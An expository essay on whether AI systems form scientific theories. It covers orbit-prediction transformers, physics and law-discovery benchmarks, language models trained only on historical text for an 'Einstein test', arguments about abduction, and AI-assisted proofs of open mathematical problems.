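The first was the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with its own random vector, so before training, neighbouring bins are no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. The researchers tried to recover the coordinates from the trained network's vectors with a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches some quantity. The R² was only about 0.86. The network's map of space was so rough that a circular orbit appeared in it as four fuzzy clouds of points. Without an accurate distance between a planet and its star, the network can't apply a law that depends on that distance.

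With smaller networks trained on simple waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Networks can avoid the problem by using the coordinates themselves instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced this result to a second problem. When a network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the star or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins, regardless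 of the amount of training data.

Even then, the network did not represent forces accurately. The third change was to limit how much of the past it could use. In Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the last two positions and the current acceleration a, which gravity causes. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

The researchers therefore trained one network that received only the last two positions and another that received the last 100. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the measurements of the ellipse, such as its length and width. The R² values were as follows.

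| What the probe looked for | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Measurements of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same design can thus end up closer to Newton or to Kepler, depending on how much of the past it receives. This is a good reply to the claim that the earlier result shows transformers cannot represent forces, but it is less impressive as a discovery of Newton's law. Liu and colleagues gave the star the same mass in every orbit, so the force per unit of a planet's mass depended only on the planet's position. In the earlier data the stars' masses varied tenfold, so two positions would not have been enough to tell how strongly a star pulls. A linear probe also shows only that a network contains some information, not that the network uses it to make predictions, which is partly why Vafa and colleagues had designed their own test.

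The limit on the past is also physics that the researchers supplied. They describe it as a minimal assumption, and it is much weaker than building in the law of gravity. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered that law from a network trained on orbits, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into its design. These results give some support to Marcus's view that learners need built-in structure, although the structure here is closer to LeCun's convolution than to an innate framework for causality.

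Adding physics to a network that still uses bins has helped less. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a network of about the same size on 100,000 orbits. When they also trained it to report angular momentum, a measure of rotation that stays constant along an orbit, its average squared error over 128 future steps fell from 0.86 to 0.14 (in units of the Earth–Sun distance squared). They then fine-tuned several versions to predict the force on a planet from 25 correct examples per orbit, and scored the predicted direction from 1 (exactly right) to −1 (opposite), with 0 for a right angle. The plain network averaged 0.34. The best version averaged 0.54, using positions relative to the star and learning how its internal representation of a planet changes between steps.

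Gravity pulls a planet straight towards its star whatever their masses, so the missing masses cannot explain why these networks get the direction so wrong.

### Ellipses were enough for prediction

Liu and colleagues found that a network that represented ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than one that represented forces, even though the theory of forces is deeper. The ellipse network received 100 positions, and fitting a curve to that many points averages out small errors, whereas a step-by-step simulation passes each error on to the next step. This result counts against many people's hope that training a network to predict well enough will force it to find the theory behind the data.

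But planetary orbits may be an unusually bad place to look for pressure towards Newton. Although Vafa and colleagues describe their data as following Newton's laws, they left out the planets' pull on one another and generated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation:

M = E − e·sin E

M increases steadily with time, e measures how elongated the ellipse is, and E is an angle that gives the planet's position on it. If a is half the ellipse's length, the planet's coordinates relative to the star are a(cos E − e) and a√(1 − e²)·sin E. These formulas include no force, and for these data Newton's theory predicts nothing beyond what the ellipses predict. It predicts more in the real solar system, where astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because its pull had moved Uranus away from its expected path.

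The experiments therefore show that accurate prediction does not always require the deepest theory of the data. They leave open whether a network would learn the forces if accurate prediction depended on them, for example in systems where several large bodies disturb one another's orbits.

### Whether Kepler's ellipses are a theory

A network that represents ellipses does have some theory. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two versions of an imaginary seventeenth-century machine that takes a date and gives the position of Mars in the sky. One draws a smooth curve through the recorded positions. The other calculates where Earth and Mars would be on simple orbits, then uses those positions to work out the direction in which an observer would see Mars. The two might agree on every date in the records, but only the second has parts that correspond to something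 in the solar system, and its method would also work for Jupiter.

One way to make the difference precise is to ask how much a theory shortens the description of the data. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding in these terms. If L(M) is the length of the model in bits and L(D | M) is the length of the data once the model is known, the model is worth having when

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

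Each of Liu and colleagues' training orbits has 100 positions, or 200 numbers. Someone who knows how these orbits work can reconstruct all 200 from just three: the ellipse's size, its elongation and the direction it points. Treating the orbits as ellipses therefore makes their description much shorter. Newton's law shortens it little further if the data contain only single planets on undisturbed orbits, but it replaces many separate rules once the data also include moons, comets and falling apples. On this account, Newton's theory is deeper because it covers a wider range of cases, and the networks' training data did not include those other cases.

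Kepler's third law relates the time a planet takes to orbit its star to the size of its orbit. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated orbits, without physical labels, whose internal patterns have frequencies that follow this law almost perfectly. Under the law, frequency falls as the orbit's size to the power of −1.5, and the measured power was −1.4991. However, the researchers knew which relation to look for and checked the network against it.

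The idea that planets move in ellipses thus meets most of the definition of a theory. It is a general claim from which many facts follow, and it allows someone to work out a planet's whole path from a few observations. But it does not include a cause for the motion. Someone who knows only Kepler's laws cannot predict what would happen to the Earth if the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, because those laws do not include the Sun's mass. The network represented enough theory to infer unstated facts and learn a new orbit from limited data, but not enough to answer a new kind of question.

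### Language models and known physics

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small trial with three 2025 language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the other values without saying that they were forces. A model that recognised the inverse-square law would have needed only one of the ten values. In one system, for example, the value was 0.0000291 at a distance of 27.0, so at a distance of 25.6 it had to be (27.0/25.6)² times as large, or about 0.0000324. Most of the models' answers were poor, and symbolic regression again found the wrong laws.

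That trial covered five solar systems, and the models are long out of date. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence. It contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. In one, an AI agent had to redo a published calculation about five-dimensional black holes in four dimensions, which had taken one of the original authors about a day. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 correctly, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists then found the errors were in their own solutions.

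GPT-6 Astra still answered 46 correctly when it could not search the web. Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature, including formulas that a human expert would have to look up. But the models could not have memorised the answers, so Astra must be able to apply existing theories to new cases. This is the fourth use of a theory, to answer new kinds of question, at least within the methods physicists already know.

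So the orbit network's failure is weak evidence about what language models can do with a known theory. The network learned from positions alone, and its training did not reward it for representing forces. A language model learns from text by people who state Newton's laws and use them to solve problems, so it predicts that text better if it can apply the laws too. The orbit result is more relevant to networks that scientists train on raw data such as gene sequences, in the hope that accurate prediction will uncover principles nobody has written down.

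*TheoPhysEval* tests whether a model can extend a known result with known techniques, not whether it can find a theory. Chandra and colleagues call its questions "turn-the-crank" problems. They add that physicists mainly aim to construct theories, that a well-defined calculation comes late in the process, and that agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The one problem that no agent solved was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. This is the closest of the 50 to the step from Kepler to Newton, but it is only one problem, and its solution depends partly on a play on the wording.

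Agents also do much worse when they have to plan the research themselves. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave them 56 projects that physicists had already carried out, with only the general instructions a supervisor might give at the start. The agents had to read the literature, choose a method, get the right numerical results and write a paper. No system passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts. Physicists who reviewed GPT-6 Astra's attempts found that its main weaknesses were loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, and that gaps in its knowledge of physics seldom caused it to fail.

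### Finding laws in unfamiliar worlds

Newton's law is in physics textbooks, so a fair test of whether language models can find laws needs worlds where different laws hold. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) provides 22 such worlds. In some, gravity weakens unusually quickly with distance. Others have invisible particles, an extra dimension, or forces that change with time. An agent places test particles, observes how they move and revises its ideas over several rounds. To pass, it must then explain the law well in words and write a program that predicts new motions well.

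Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 11 models tested, passed 26% of the worlds on average at the first attempt and 50% with five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed 22% and 36%, so, as with the orbits, the best predictor did not have the best theory. Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust its numbers, while Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely to change the idea behind the law. Both models had the most trouble with hidden structure, such as invisible particles.

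These models had a large advantage over the orbit network. They could choose their own experiments, and they already had concepts such as force, charge and field. They also started with the information that there was a law to find and that it might be unusual. As in ARC-AGI-3, they could succeed by combining familiar ideas. Researchers have begun to test whether models trained only on old texts can invent new theories.

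In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction to look for a law and prompted language models only to explore. The models explored a simulated room with balls and boxes, where they could push and throw things and build simple instruments. In 14 of the 15 versions of the room, one physical law differed from the real one. For example, two balls might rise into the air whenever they came close together. A report counted as a discovery only if another language model judged that it stated the altered law correctly and supported it with experiments.

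GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its attempts, and the other 11 models never succeeded. In one room, a hidden force drove a red ball north but stopped for a while whenever the model pushed or threw something. GPT-6 Astra noticed the ball start moving again, dropped the test it had planned and measured the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's reports were well supported, but most described only part of the law. In one case, it established that two red balls attract each other but did not check how the attraction depends on distance or whether other red balls behave the same way. It usually stopped after about 40 turns, whether the limit was 100 or 500. When Yang and colleagues told it that the laws might be different and gave it a clue about each room, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

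## Language models trained only on old texts

The laws in an invented world tend to be variations on laws that physicists already know. Researchers can also train a model only on texts from before a real theory was invented and see whether it finds that theory. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. If it could, Hassabis said, "that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence), as Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports.

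The cutoff is necessary because today's models have read the answer, along with many textbooks that retell how Einstein found it.

Other researchers have worked out a fuller protocol for what is now called the Einstein test:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. Experts choose a historical breakthrough and assemble everything people knew before it. The system has no other source of knowledge.
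3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time faced, without pointing to clues that look important only in hindsight.
4. The system can request experimental results. The testers supply any that the equipment of the period could have produced. If it could not, the system may design its own experiment, which the testers have to carry out.
5. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

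The attempts so far have been much simpler.

### GPT-1900 and talkie

The independent researcher Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then described to it observations that physicists of the time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese digest of a report in *Nature*, the model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905. The model also produced statements close to the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Most of its answers were failures that imitated the language of old physics books, and Hla considers the model too small for meaningful reasoning.

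Even the good answers depended partly on hindsight, because Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which is a large part of the discovery. The third step of the protocol is meant to prevent this kind of help.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. The cutoff is too late to test whether the model can come up with relativity, but researchers could test it on later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 account of a general computing machine.

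In an easier test, Levine and colleagues looked at whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program them. They put a few short Python programs in the prompt and asked for new ones. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One example program encoded a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a modest case of learning from few examples, though the model needed only the idea of undoing an operation.

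### How later knowledge leaks in

It is hard to keep later knowledge out of the training texts. An earlier version of talkie reproduced facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the current one reproduces some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such knowledge can get in through wrong dates in library records, modern introductions to old books, and software for turning scanned pages into text, which sometimes inserts modern facts.

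*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces how information about two later events, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, leaked into the training data of its model, TypewriterLM. The information came from long-running series that had started before 1913. It leaked in because the library's records gave every volume in a series the date of the first.

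Fine-tuning can introduce later knowledge too. Hla fine-tuned GPT-1900 on answers that a modern language model had written freely, and Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made from the words of a passage published before the cutoff, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

Researchers measure leakage in two ways. They can calculate how much a description of an event surprises the model:

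surprise = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes

P(text) is the probability the model assigns to the whole description, and a byte is roughly one letter. A score of 1 means each byte was, on average, as hard to guess as a coin toss. The score rises for events around and after the cutoff in models trained on old texts, but stays nearly flat in a modern Llama model.

The other way is to describe an event and have the model explain it. Luo and colleagues did this with 1,744 events from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of events for which each model could add something correct to the description.

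| Model | Cutoff | Weights (billions) | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

These leaks look tiny (0.9% is about nine events), but the models also fail to recall much of what was certainly in their training data. Talkie could explain only about half of the earlier events, so its training data probably covered more later events than its answers show. A quiz about historical events would also miss a physics textbook from after the cutoff, and a single one could spoil the test.

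Some researchers avoid the problem by not using a cutoff. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms, although a capable model might still recognise the discoveries. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, built simulated environments that follow different laws, similar to the altered worlds in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes found the hidden law.

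### Why the failures say little so far

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, which comes to about 2 × 10²² for talkie. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10²³, or 15 times as many. Marcus and Davis used GPT-3 as an example of poor reasoning, and nobody would expect it to work out general relativity, even though its training text described the theory.

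Old text is also worse training material. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from the same text typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

Talkie has a "modern twin", trained with the same design and amount of computing but on text from the web. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. A twin like this could make the Einstein test much more informative. If the twin can't follow the derivation of general relativity after reading about it, we can't learn anything about invention from the old-text model's failure to invent the theory. A fair test therefore needs both models to be large enough that the twin can follow the derivation.

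No such pair exists yet. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be much less capable than those that now do physics calculations. A 1911 cutoff would also leave less text than a 1930 one. Developers might make the model more capable by also training it on mathematical exercises from the period, whose answers a program can check.

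The year 1911 is a strange cutoff for a test of invention. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A complete library of 1911 therefore contains the idea that many people consider his greatest leap. A system trained on that library could have read this first step, though it would still have to discover that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and find the equations. An English-only model like talkie would miss the idea because Einstein wrote in German. A cutoff before 1907 would be a better test.

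### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot jump

Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, thinks more text and computing power will not be enough. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the step from experience to new axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory. The title comes from a letter in which Einstein drew this step as a jump.

Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If iguanas lay eggs and this animal is an iguana, then it lays eggs. Induction finds a rule from many cases, such as concluding that iguanas lay eggs after seeing many that do. Abduction guesses at an explanation for something surprising. If there are eggs in the terrarium, one of the animals may be an iguana. Abduction can also propose a new rule. Zahavy grants that AI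 has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but he thinks that general relativity required abduction.

He argues against induction on the grounds that Newton's theory left almost nothing to correct. Training a network means reducing its errors, and the one known error in Newton's account of gravity concerned Mercury, whose orbit slowly turns. The theory explained all of this turning except 43 seconds of arc per century. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the error was about 0.1 seconds of arc per orbit, or one part in 12.5 million of a full circle. Astronomers assumed that an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan, caused it.

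The error was small, but astronomers had measured it well enough to know that it was real, and Einstein used it. By Zahavy's own account, the failure of his draft theory to explain Mercury's orbit was one of the reasons why he gave it up in 1915. His final theory predicts that the orbit turns by this angle each time round:

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, which adds up to 43 seconds of arc per century. The formula has no adjustable number that could have been chosen to fit the observations. So the data helped Einstein choose between theories, though they did not suggest the right one.

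Newton's theory also contained a coincidence. It uses mass in two ways, as resistance to being pushed (mᵢ) and as the thing that gravity pulls on (m_g). For a falling object,

mᵢ·a = m_g·g

All objects fall with the same acceleration only if inertial and gravitational mass are equal, and by Einstein's time experiments had shown that they are, to about one part in a billion. Zahavy takes this precision as a sign that Newton's theory was in no trouble. But the theory didn't explain why the masses are equal, and Einstein called the equality an "uncommonly peculiar experimental law". A network that only predicts how objects fall would have no error to correct. A language model also learns from what people write about things that puzzle them, so it could have encountered this problem, and Zahavy allows that an AI could notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the theory of electromagnetism.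 His argument is therefore strong against models that learn only from measurements, such as the transformer trained on orbits, but weaker against models that learn from scientific literature.

General relativity is also an extreme example. Max Planck, by contrast, had plenty of data when he introduced energy quanta in 1900 to explain measurements of the light from hot objects. Even if induction cannot account for general relativity, it may still account for much of the rest of physics.

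Some researchers see scientific discovery as compression, the search for the shortest description of what we observe. On this view, Einstein was looking for one theory that would cover both gravity and inertia. Zahavy replies that the theory's simplicity was visible only at the end. A machine looking for short descriptions would have added Vulcan to Newton's theory instead of trying curved geometry, which makes the description more complicated at first. This is a good objection to a search that accepts only immediate improvements, but a search can also keep a worse theory for a while, as Einstein did for years.

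Zahavy then argues that axioms cannot be deduced, because deduction starts from them. This is true, but a machine could still propose axioms, deduce their consequences and keep the ones that work, as Goodman and colleagues' program did with its theories of causality. Nobody could list all the possible axioms of physics, though, so the hard part is coming up with good ones to test.

### Whether the jump needs a body

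The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* explains that Zahavy distinguishes two levels of abduction. A doctor uses the ordinary kind to match symptoms to a known disease, and Zahavy concedes that language models can do this. The harder kind, "manipulative abduction", means inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words. Zahavy thinks it requires a physical simulation, in the imagination or in a machine. Einstein, for example, imagined being inside a closed box accelerating through empty space. Dropped objects would seem to fall as they do on Earth, so he supposed that gravity and acceleration are the same thing.

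Feeling can explain only part of this. Newton's mechanics already implies that dropped objects behave alike in the two cases. Einstein's bold step was to suppose that everything else does too, including light. Suppose that a beam of light crosses a box 3 metres wide that is accelerating upwards at 9.8 metres per second per second. The crossing takes about 10⁻⁸ seconds, and in that time the box gains

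½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres

on the light. To someone inside, the beam bends downwards by less than the width of a proton. If the two situations really are equivalent, gravity must bend light as well. No one could ever have felt this. It follows from a principle and a short calculation, both of which fit on a page.

Zahavy also relies on Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. The remark is fair evidence of how Einstein found the idea, but it doesn't show that nobody could find it another way.

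As a remedy, Zahavy proposes an interactive world model, such as a successor to Google's Genie, in which an AI could cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens. Hassabis seems to agree. According to *the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026), he thinks AI needs to understand the world of atoms and calls imagination "a type of simulation". A simulator might well suggest ideas, but one trained on ordinary video would contain only everyday physics. It could show objects falling in the accelerating box, but it would have no information about whether gravity bends light.

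Zahavy concedes that a modern language model, given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, could plausibly derive general relativity. The mathematician David Hilbert was in a similar position in November 1915, when he already knew Einstein's main ideas and was racing him to the equations. Deriving the equations was most of the hard work. Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann had considered nearly the right ones by 1913, but lost two years because they wrongly concluded that these did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Zahavy thinks a machine could have found this error by trying different combinations of assumptions.

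The concession is hard to test, because any model strong enough to attempt the derivation has already been trained on it. It also weakens the case for the 1911 cutoff. If the texts available in 1911 include the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, a system could pass Hassabis's test mostly by doing what Zahavy already expects machines to do.

### The price of guessing

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, also treat discovery as abduction, and have tried to work out how much of it to expect. They suppose that between the facts a model has read and the vast number of plain falsehoods lies a "frontier" of statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. A model that makes discoveries has to guess on this frontier, and some of its guesses will be false. If its guesses there are true with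 average probability γ, then

discoveries / false guesses = γ / (1 − γ)

A γ of 0.5 means one false guess for each discovery, and a γ of 0.1 means nine.

How often a model ventures beyond what it has read depends on μ, the share of its training data made up of facts that appear only once. The reasoning is like a naturalist's: if many of the species in a sample turned up only once, there are probably many more still to find. Leaving out corrections for sample size and for how well the model's probabilities match the data, Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that

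α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ expected share of discoveries ≤ βμ

Here α and β are the lowest and highest probabilities that a frontier statement is true, and ρ is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. If μ is 0.2, α is 0.1, and β and ρ are both 0.5, then between 1% and 10% of the model's output should be discoveries.

They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would have a given effect. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training data with more one-off facts led to more discoveries in both model families they tried.

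So language models can find things nobody has told them, but each of these discoveries is a single formula or DNA sequence, not a theory. The result also suggests that GPT-1900's remark about separate pulses of light may have been one good guess among many. If a model can't tell which of its guesses are good, a person with hindsight has to pick them out.

### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

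In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that people, unlike machines, can hold a belief that the available data do not support and then produce data that do. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Around 1900, many attempts had failed and eminent scientists thought powered flight impossible or very far off, but the Wright brothers believed it could be done. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. Because the published figures for lift were unreliable, they built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes, and they flew in 1903. Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything published by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, and expect that it would repeat the majority view that the Earth was at the centre of the universe.

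The Wright brothers' example clearly shows that a theory can guide people to evidence they would not otherwise have collected. It is less clear that their belief went against the data. Birds are heavier than air, and people had already flown in gliders, so the brothers disagreed mainly with expert opinion about what the data meant. A language model trained on both sides of a dispute can also argue for the less popular one. And a model that can run experiments, as in the simulated worlds with altered laws, is not limited to data that people have already collected.

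Boldness is not enough. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that Newton also worked hard at alchemy and looked for hidden prophecies in the Bible. Zahavy suggests that inventive machines may need strong convictions, such as Kepler's belief in the central place of the Sun. Leslie, in his newsletter *The Ruffian*, adds the example of Michael Faraday, whose Christian faith led him to expect unity among the forces of nature. In machine learning terms, such a conviction is an inductive bias. It helped Kepler and Faraday because it happened to suit the problem, and people whose convictions did not suit their problems are mostly forgotten.

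Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, are more worried about the direction of research. Human physics moved, very roughly, from predicting patterns to equations that fit the data, and then to theories based on principles. AI in physics seems to them to be going backwards. Early programs such as BACON and Eureqa looked for explicit equations, whereas the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for the weather, predict very accurately without providing any. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries into three categories:

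- new solutions and predictions, such as the shape of a protein;
- new equations and laws, such as Kepler's;
- new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity.

They find examples by AI in the first two categories but none in the third. They think AI lacks the judgement to tell which questions are worth years of work. Scientists rarely write this judgement down, so models have little to learn it from, and training also pulls models towards a field's consensus.

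The trend depends on which systems one picks, and Shalyt and colleagues say it reflects what people have chosen to build. Weather forecasters want forecasts, and protein folding may have no simple theory. Language models that write out and test the rules of an unfamiliar game are moving the other way, from prediction to explicit theory. The lack of systems in the third category is better evidence, though few physicists have produced work that belongs there either.

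### Few people invent theories

Most people have general intelligence but never invent a scientific theory. Thousands of physicists in 1911 had access to the same libraries as Einstein and did not find general relativity. Failing the Einstein test therefore does not show a lack of general intelligence.

Hassabis can answer that he is comparing machines with the human mind in general, not with a typical person. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he takes AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Since one human brain produced general relativity, that range includes inventing theories. The definition is consistent, but it sets the standard by humanity's rarest achievements. Ng (2026), in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, instead uses what he says the public expects, which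 is a computer that can do most or all knowledge work. A machine could meet this standard without proposing a new law of nature.

Marcus and Davis's argument requires less than the Einstein test, because a person can fit new facts into theories learned from parents and teachers. A child can work out that an iguana eats and breathes from what others have taught her about animals. A system that failed the Einstein test could still have theories and use them well.

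But inventing theories may be more ordinary than Einstein's example suggests. If Gopnik and Meltzoff are right, babies form small theories about hidden objects and drop them when they fail. An adult who works out why the car won't start on damp mornings does much the same. Such theories are new only to the person who forms them, but a general intelligence could hardly do without the ability to form them. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and the rooms with altered physics test this ability more directly than training a model only on texts up to 1911 does. The leading models now do very well on the games, but even GPT-6 Astra seldom found the whole law in the rooms.

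## AI proofs of open mathematical problems

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These results are the hardest evidence for a sceptic like Marcus to explain. Mathematics consists largely of definitions and general claims from which other facts follow, so it is hard to see how a system without theories could solve these problems.

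In October, a model on its own found the main idea for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. By contrast, Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months before they proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859 while studying how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He used the zeta function, which equals both a sum over the whole numbers and a product over the primes:

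ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) · 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) · 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) · …

These formulas hold when s is greater than 1, but mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The values of s that make the function zero, called its zeros, determine how far the primes deviate from their average density. Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly 1/2. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that thousands of published results assume this hypothesis.

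A weighted count of the primes shows what is at stake. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Then, summing over all n up to y, define

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where γ is about 0.577. The sum counts the primes, and the other terms subtract most of what their average density predicts. For y = 10, the sum is 9.11 and the terms subtract 7.25, so G is 1.86. If the hypothesis is true, G always stays within about 0.05√y of 1.84, apart from a tiny correction. A zero with a real part of 0.6 would instead make G swing up and down by amounts that grow like y^0.6. (For a trillion, y^0.6 is about 16 million and √y is 1 million.) Since the swings would go both ways, it is enough to prove that G never rises too high.

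*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes proving the upper limit as the difficult part of the argument. Standard analysis then rules out zeros to the right of the line, and a symmetry of the function rules out zeros to the left.

The difficult part derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for a simpler version of the problem, about curves over finite number systems. To find an upper limit on the number of points on a curve, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times at each of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero of multiplicity m at every point, there are at most d/m points. For example, a degree of 1,000 and a multiplicity of 20 give at most 50 points.

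Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for the whole numbers. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with theta lifts. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind. To handle primes up to about x, Claude proposed a chain of about √x lifts, or roughly a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

The mathematician Baiying Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, shows why this length works. He finds an upper and a lower limit for the same volume, which he calculates from the lifted functions. The upper limit falls by m·R, where m is the length of the chain and R is, apart from some differences in weighting, G(x)/x. The lower limit does not contain R. As the upper limit can't be below the lower one,

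m·R ≤ E, and so R ≤ E/m

E combines the errors, and Liu can make it grow as slowly as any small power of x. Since m is about √x, R is at most about 1/√x, so G grows at most slightly faster than √x. The length of the chain plays the same role as multiplicity in Stepanov's d/m.

Alpöge says that he had found a way to combine two ideas in a simpler setting and that he steered the work towards a similar setting for the whole numbers. Claude then did much of the technical work in areas where Alpöge had little expertise.

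The argument is built from existing components, including theta lifts, the Galois representations that number theorists attach to highly symmetric functions, and methods from Iwasawa theory. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The main novelty is a construction that uses a long chain of lifts in place of multiplicity. This is a new idea by any ordinary standard, but it concerns how to use existing concepts.

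### From 17 million lines to a readable proof

Alpöge published a four-page note and a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The archive contained 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Sutherland (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) and others checked the proof with several independently written programs, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in it the next day. According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end at that point.

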